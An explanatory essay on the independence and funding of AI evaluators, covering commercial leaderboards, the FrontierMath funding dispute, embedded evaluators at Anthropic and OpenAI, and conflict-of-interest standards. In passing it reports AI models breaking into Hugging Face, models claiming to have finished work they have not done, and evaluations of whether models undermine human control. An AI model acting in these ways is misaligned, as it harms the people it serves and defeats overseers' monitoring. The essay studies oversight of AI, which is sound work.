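Academic evaluators have links to industry beyond credits. Uhura tested OpenAI's models and used the company's credits, and several of the paper's authors worked there. At the 2024 workshop, an OpenAI manager cited the company's collaboration with Stanford on the HELM tests, which have covered OpenAI's models. Neither example shows that anyone changed a result, but readers of a drug trial would want to know about similar ties.

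It is hard to say how common industry funding is. Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder for only 998 of 6,517 papers, a total that includes papers by company researchers. Of those 998, 29.3% had company money and 85.5% had government money, including some that had both. The share of all papers with company money could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the other papers had any, to 89%, if all of them did. The language model used to extract the information missed many details about GPUs, so it may have missed some funding statements too.

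Joint posts create a more direct conflict of interest than grants, because the researcher is also employed by an AI company. The influence of career prospects is harder to assess. A doctoral student who hopes to work at OpenAI might avoid embarrassing it, and no disclosure form would reveal this. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on analogy with auditors and advisers, whom Moore and others found to favour the side they worked for. Academics also have a motive to find faults, since exposing one in a famous model can build a young researcher's reputation. That could encourage exaggerated findings as well as honest ones.

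Disclosure lets readers be more sceptical, but it doesn't remove the bias. The Cochrane reviewers could identify which drug studies had industry sponsors, and those studies still reported more favourable results. Defenders of academic evaluation can still argue that disclosure and open methods reduce these problems.

Open methods are a stronger safeguard, because a sceptic can check the work without trusting the people who did it. Uhura translates two public benchmarks, so others can examine the questions and the translations. AfroBench includes a smaller version of its test that other groups can run more cheaply. But publishing the questions lets developers train on them. Open methods also can't reveal a test that researchers decided not to run because it might upset a sponsor.

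Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test of an open-weight model on the same weights, whoever paid for the original study. But if a company changes or withdraws a closed model, researchers can no longer check the result with the published questions and code alone.

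## Can startups and commercial leaderboards be neutral?

Startups can raise money for evaluation far faster than universities. Arena, the company that runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reached $100 million in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about ten times what Congress gives the US government's testing centre each year. But Arena ranks models made by some of its customers, so a low ranking can offend a client.

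### Who pays for independent testing

Every source of money gives someone the power to hurt an evaluator by withdrawing it.

| Source of money | Example | Whose displeasure would cost the evaluator money |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Arena's private evaluations | Developers that dislike their results |
| Fees from buyers | Artificial Analysis's subscriptions | Businesses that find the advice unreliable |
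| Data sales | Design Arena's records of which answers people prefer | Developers that use the data to improve their models |
| Investment | Arena and Vals AI | Investors who want growth, or who also own shares in a developer |
| Grants | Epoch AI | The foundation or donor |

Developers are natural customers because they want tests before a launch and can afford them. But there are few leading developers, so a small evaluator depends heavily on each one. Design Arena, a startup with about 10 employees, gets most of its revenue from a small number of large customers, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Leading developers pay it for private evaluations, launch-day benchmarking and data on people's preferences. A developer can also train on the preference data it buys and then score higher on the seller's own leaderboard.

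An evaluator has the best incentive to be accurate when the businesses that buy models pay its fees, because a business that chose a poor model on its advice would have reason to stop paying. But a business that has already built its products on one model may prefer to hear that it chose well, as an investor who already owns a bond might.

Investors usually want fast growth, which makes big contracts with developers attractive. Some also own stakes in several evaluators. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the August 2026 funding round of Vals AI, which tests models on professional work. The firm has also invested in Arena, so a buyer who checks one evaluator against the other is comparing two companies with a shared investor.

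An evaluator funded by grants doesn't need to please customers, but it can come to depend on a single donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists the large donations it has received in *Funders*. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave about 96% of the money in the entries that state an amount, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner, and that it charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients.

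### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang. Grants and donations funded it at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, a TechCrunch article from January 2026. In March 2024, Lambert gave two reasons in Interconnects for trusting the leaderboard: a nonprofit maintained it, and most of the funding came from "other technology companies". He thought the leaderboard's performance was limited because it was hard to know what users were asking the models.

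Angelopoulos, Chiang and Ion Stoica founded a company from the project in April 2025. Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised the project, also co-founded the software company Databricks. Arena raised money three times in the next 18 months. The figures below come from Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, the company's announcement (LMArena (2026)) and *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, an article by Yang (杨, 2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

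| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | None |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (in June) |

The University of California's investment arm co-led the January round, so the university where the project began now has a financial stake in it. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Both have also invested in developers whose models Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

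The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025. It gives developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of their models' performance, based on users' votes. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to refine their models. According to Sacra, customers pay based on how many evaluations, votes and prompts they use. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, which gives it a financial reason to keep its rules on private testing generous, even though such testing can inflate scores.

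Arena's main safeguard is that users vote without knowing which models they are comparing. Developers can't buy those votes from Arena, and the company says it would not sell a ranking either. *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (TBPN Digest, 2026) presents the argument that accepting even a nine-figure payment for first place would destroy the platform's value. As a further safeguard, Arena prohibits hiding a public model's score.

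Blind voting protects individual votes from bias, but Arena also makes decisions that affect the ranking. It chooses which models to include, how often users see each one and how many private versions a developer may test. A company running a leaderboard could use these decisions to favour its biggest customers without changing any votes. Nothing in Arena's published record proves that it has done so, but it has much more money at stake in these decisions than the university project did.

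### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis also started as a side project. In 2023, co-founder Micah Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and could not find independent figures on the quality, speed and cost of the models he might use. He and George Cameron launched a public website in January 2024. At the time, running all its tests cost them hundreds of dollars. Two years later, they said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that they had just over 20 staff.

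Artificial Analysis has two groups of customers. Businesses that use AI subscribe to its data and reports, with prices starting at $417 a month per user (*Access the world's leading insights on AI*), and AI companies pay for private benchmarks of their own products. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron said that there was no commercial model around the public tests. But a developer can be a private client while also appearing in the public ranking. Unlike Arena, Artificial Analysis also has paying subscribers who want accurate results, but how much this protects its neutrality depends on their share of its revenue.

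Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself because developers' own scores are hard to compare. Hill-Smith cited Google, which gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples for every topic to beat GPT-4 on MMLU. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and repeats its tests until it is 95% confident that a model's overall score is accurate to within about one point.

Artificial Analysis's most unusual safeguard is a "mystery shopper" policy. Developers sometimes give evaluators private access to a new model, and could serve them a better model than customers get. Artificial Analysis therefore repeats its tests on the public service, using accounts that developers cannot link to it. It tells developers about the policy in advance. According to Hill-Smith, none has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat.

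The secret-account policy would expose a developer that gave evaluators a special model, but not one that trained its public model to do well on the tests, because the secret account would reach the same model. Meta gave evaluators a special model in a different way, with its customised Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Hill-Smith accepted that developers target whatever evaluators measure, and thought the only remedy was to keep building new tests.

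Some of the tests also rely on the companies being ranked. Artificial Analysis adapted its test of office work from an OpenAI test and used a Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, to grade the answers. The founders said they had checked for bias towards Google's own models and found none. Other researchers could test this claim by grading the same answers with a different model.

Artificial Analysis lists the interview's host, Shawn Wang (known as swyx), among its backers. His podcast's introduction calls the company the "independent gold standard" for AI benchmarking. The interview is good evidence of what the founders say they do, but weaker evidence that they always do it.

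### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI. A good benchmark of this kind is expensive because professional mathematicians have to write and check every problem. One outsider estimated the cost at $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements and a reported payment of $300 to $1,000 per problem.

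Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly.

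Epoch AI asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced o3. The model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune (2025)). On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper included thanks to OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but no explanation that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

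The full arrangement became public in January 2025, after one of Epoch AI's contractors published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email or enter them into common online tools. Many did not know that an AI company was paying for the work or could see it. The Decoder reports that most had believed only Epoch AI would use the problems.

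Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency. He explained that the contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI. Epoch AI later added that it had been free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, but had told only some of them. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many contributors didn't know that an AI company was the sponsor.

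Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics wanted the promise in writing, but even a written promise would have let a developer test dozens of experimental models on the benchmark and keep the methods that raised the score. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders had no way to check this.

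Besiroglu had written as if Epoch AI already had a set of problems hidden from OpenAI, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that it was still developing one and had not yet verified the 25% score. Glazer personally believed that the score was legitimate.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that this did not show OpenAI had lied, because its December results had included a lower figure that matched. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems (180 rather than 290). ARC Prize also said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI had misused its access.

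Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report later tests that compared results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with results on problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems.

| OpenAI model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it did not |
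|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the Tier 4 problems it could see than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. They did worse, which is good evidence against cheating, particularly because Epoch AI withheld the questions as well as the solutions. However, the withheld problems may have been easier.

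The result for Tiers 1–3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had all 290 questions and lacked the solutions to only 53. With so few problems in that group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The observed gap of 10 points is consistent with no advantage, as Epoch AI noted, but also with an advantage of up to about 25 points. A comparison with Google's or Anthropic's models would help, because those companies never had the solutions. If their models showed the same gap, the problems whose solutions OpenAI had were probably just easier.

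None of this settles how o3 got its score in 2024, but other companies can outscore the sponsor on FrontierMath. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 in June 2026, with 88%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. All models' scores rose, though their ranking stayed broadly the same. The errors had lowered everyone's scores for more than a year, while the dispute over funding drew attention to OpenAI's access. The earlier comparisons between visible and withheld problems used the uncorrected set, which is another reason to treat them cautiously.

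Epoch AI changed its practices after the dispute. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and it now discloses OpenAI's role on its FrontierMath pages. It also built a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions that mathematicians have been unable to solve. Nobody knows the answers, so they can't be leaked, and a computer program checks each proposed solution.

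Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the pilot, which the foundation Schmidt Sciences funded. Epoch AI owns the new benchmark and sells access to the checking programs, which it promises to offer to everyone on the same terms. This is a clear improvement on giving one company exclusive access, but OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

### When reputation keeps an evaluator honest

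Commercial evaluators have the advantage of being able to offer employees shares, expand quickly and build tests without waiting for a grant. Vals AI said it had tripled its team in six months, while a typical academic project in Hao and colleagues' survey took about four months.

Their defenders also argue that an evaluator has nothing to sell except its reputation. This is a good reason to expect evaluators to refuse outright bribes. Suppose a developer secretly offers Arena $100 million for first place, and exposure would wipe out Arena's $3.1 billion value. The bribe would be worth taking only if the chance of exposure were below about 3% (100 ÷ 3,100). Employees, rivals and outside researchers are watching, so no sensible owner would take that risk.

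Smaller favours are harder to deter. Suppose instead that Arena adopts a rule that slightly helps its largest customers and that it could defend in public. If there is a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would reduce Arena's value by 2%, or $62 million, the expected cost is $3.1 million. A company with $100 million in revenue could easily have a customer worth more than $3.1 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why an evaluator that would never sell a ranking might still bend its rules.

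Reputation protects buyers best when they can discover errors themselves. A customer can find out within an hour of using a model if Artificial Analysis has overstated its speed. But if an evaluator misses a rare, dangerous behaviour, the customer may never encounter it, and the people it harms may not be customers. In the FrontierMath case, a contractor with inside knowledge, not the market, discovered the undisclosed arrangement.

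Buyers also need alternatives. A business that distrusts one set of automated tests can pay for another or run its own. Chatbot Arena is harder to replace because its ranking depends on people's votes, and it had collected 82 million of them by June 2026. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Chatbot Arena as influencing funding, product launches and publicity. A developer that left in protest would disappear from a ranking that investors and journalists read.

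Arena's readers use the leaderboard for free, so they have no payments to withdraw. Singh and colleagues published their criticism in April 2025. Arena raised $100 million the following month and reached $100 million in annualised revenue about a year later. Its customers may have found the criticism unfair, or the largest developers may not have minded rules that favoured them.

Hill-Smith considers rivalry between developers a safeguard. It would probably expose an evaluator that favoured one developer, but it offers little protection against a test that is too easy on all of them. Credit rating agencies faced the same problem, since every company that issued bonds could gain from generous ratings. Lenient tests matter more as commercial evaluators move into safety. Arena now ranks models on alignment, counting how often they take actions that nobody asked for, attribute statements to the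 wrong source, or claim to have finished work they have not done. A developer can advertise first place in such a ranking even if every model on it is unsafe.

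## Are outside evaluators working inside AI companies independent?

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs their permission to test an unreleased model. In September 2026, several AI companies said they would go further and host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and have access to its models in training, internal records and staff. This should raise d, the evaluator's chance of finding a serious flaw. But the company still sets the terms and can end the arrangement, which may lower r, the chance that the evaluator reports what it finds.

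### From pledge to accord

The pledges followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught that behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. In an essay that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as a candidate. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge in full and rejects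 the comparison, because bank supervisors work for the government and banks cannot opt out of them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 29 September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an agreement at the White House, which Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to working with external auditors, who would check that the companies' controls and monitoring are effective and that their models do not break into other systems. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it, and reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and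 need not publish the findings.

The accord's terms are therefore much weaker than what Amodei or Altman had promised. A company could arguably satisfy it by hiring a friendly auditor for a short visit and keeping the report to itself.

### Anthropic's terms

METR, the nonprofit that built RE-Bench, received the deepest access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started work with company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

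According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

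Accenture's role could become the largest by spending. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, about two and a half times the £60 million a year that the British government planned for AISI.

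Accenture has money and knows how businesses use AI, but it is less independent than METR. It earns fees by helping companies and governments deploy AI, so a report that frightened customers away from AI models could hurt its sales. If any of Anthropic's billion pays for Accenture's work, Accenture will also have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. Anthropic acknowledged that embedded evaluation has no settled funding system and no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

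### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with a defined task. The four are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings).

| Evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
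| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
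| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examine models' internal states during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo Research will examine four claims OpenAI would like to be able to make: that training did not reward models for undermining their controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR will study a reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an agreement that lets METR set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz thinks all four organisations are good choices but compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

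Transluce's access falls short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team, and the stated purpose is to screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

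Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research's evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so a worried engineer might reasonably decide to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

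Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee says in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but the public may learn only that some information is missing.

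The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. It would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release because of its test results. If Transluce had found a dangerous tendency in that model, it could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete findings, but not the public. Many of the incidents that led to the September pledges involved models that companies had not released.

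OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask evaluators to delay publication. Some delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But OpenAI can replace a leading model within about two months, so a report delayed by a few weeks could come out when customers are about to move to the next model.

### Unpaid evaluators and free tokens

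Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment from the companies for these assessments, although OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide equipment. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries.

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its funders include the UK's AISI. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, seven times what Congress gives the American testing centre each year. No single AI company could bankrupt METR by withdrawing its support.

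METR accepts free tokens from AI companies. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product, and that METR's could be worth millions of dollars. The objection is stronger for the tokens METR uses for its general research and engineering, which are closer to a gift because METR would otherwise have to pay for them. Tokens that METR spends testing the company's own model are a cost of the test, like the electricity a factory inspector uses on site.

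### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first major report from the new arrangements appeared on 5 November. It concerned a claim in Anthropic's August risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The speed-up matters because AI that helps build better AI could shorten the time available to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they started a month before Amodei's pledge and never had unrestricted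 access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The report is therefore better evidence of what METR could do with good access than of what it could do with the fuller access announced in October.

METR's main measurement used an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had climbed the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

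These numbers do not flatly contradict Anthropic's public claim. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast (1 + 0.8), still below 2. METR also had data up to October, while Anthropic had described the situation in the summer.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its risk report than in the public one, which an outsider with only the public report could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested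 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR went further in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is better evidence of METR's honesty than its headline estimate, because it is harder to see how Anthropic gained from it. The finding that AP (2026) reported, "Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast", alarmed people who want to slow AI down, but it may have pleased investors two weeks before Anthropic went public.

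### Access without evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern in a report about how to speed up AI research, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

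METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing. But they cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title. To produce evidence, an evaluator with access still needs a test that could have come out differently and results that someone else can examine. Six people could spend a year at Anthropic and still learn little if they had no clear question, or learn a lot and be unable to show it to anyone. After Anthropic's October announcement, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.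 Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

If a second evaluator, such as Apollo Research, saw the same redacted evidence and made its own estimate, readers could compare two judgements without the secrets becoming public. In METR's assessment, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, so an independent team's choices would be informative.

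### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, tried to set terms before the companies settled their own. On 18 September it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories. They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should control their own reports. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.
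- Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive them.
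- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Nathan Lambert and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed. So did the heads of several evaluation organisations, including Transluce, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to meeting this list on access, while OpenAI's fall well short. OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators and gives Transluce a direct route to a board committee. Accenture fits the first condition poorly if much of its work for businesses that deploy AI involves Anthropic's models.

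The letter also points to AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard for independent evaluations, which is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. AEF-1 bars the company being evaluated from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist covers specific conflicts, such as shares in the company and staff who also work for it or a direct competitor. METR has used AEF-1 in its reports, and Transluce has promised to use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

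### Conflicts that the checklist misses

Joe Bak-Coleman's first essay on the Forum, in November, traced its members' ties to AI companies and donors. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman published a second essay, about that standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that an evaluator could have several serious conflicts of interest and still answer every question on the standard's checklist satisfactorily.

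The clearest gap in the checklist is past and possible future work for the company. The checklist has a question about whether any evaluators "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, recently finished consulting there or is waiting for a job offer can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

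One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist entry for simultaneous employment still read "No". Bak-Coleman also names a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks, however, is METR's own list of disclosures. The general rule in AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts whether or not the checklist asks about them, and job talks are plainly relevant. METR's conflict policy is broader still, requiring staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether publishing them would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". METR followed the general rule in this case, but a less careful evaluator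 could disclose only what the checklist asks about. Adding a question about the past four years and current job talks would cover most of what the checklist misses.

Disclosure did not remove the conflict, though. An evaluator hoping for an offer from Anthropic could lean towards the company's view without noticing, as the auditors in Moore's experiments did. METR could have kept that person off the assessment, but it had only two and a half full-time staff on it, so losing one would have greatly reduced its capacity. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators mention conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which in other industries make people wait before moving between a company and the body that checks it.

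AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar its competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now examining the internal states of OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar it from doing the work. Bak-Coleman accepts that no public information shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

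OpenAI may also have influence over Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire might write a harsh report to please a shareholder that competes with OpenAI or a kind one to please a possible buyer, and there is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out. American heart associations let the experts who write their medical guidelines discuss recommendations affected by similar conflicts, but not vote on them. Goodfire could likewise help OpenAI's researchers find faults without anyone treating its findings as an independent verdict.

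Rules about family and friends are harder to write. AEF-1 covers shares held by an evaluator's spouse or partner, but its specific questions don't cover a sister's shares in the company or a close friendship with the head of the team under review. Gyges thinks that METR staff would often have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

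METR's reasonable-outsider test is broad enough to cover friendships, but METR's staff apply it to themselves. People who have spent years in the same small community as the researchers they evaluate may underestimate how these ties look to outsiders. A rule against all such friendships would exclude many of the few hundred people qualified to do the work, so it makes more sense to take someone off a particular assessment than to bar them from the field.

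Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. METR's rules partly address this by barring donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, but this restriction does not cover investors who are not employees. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that the programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

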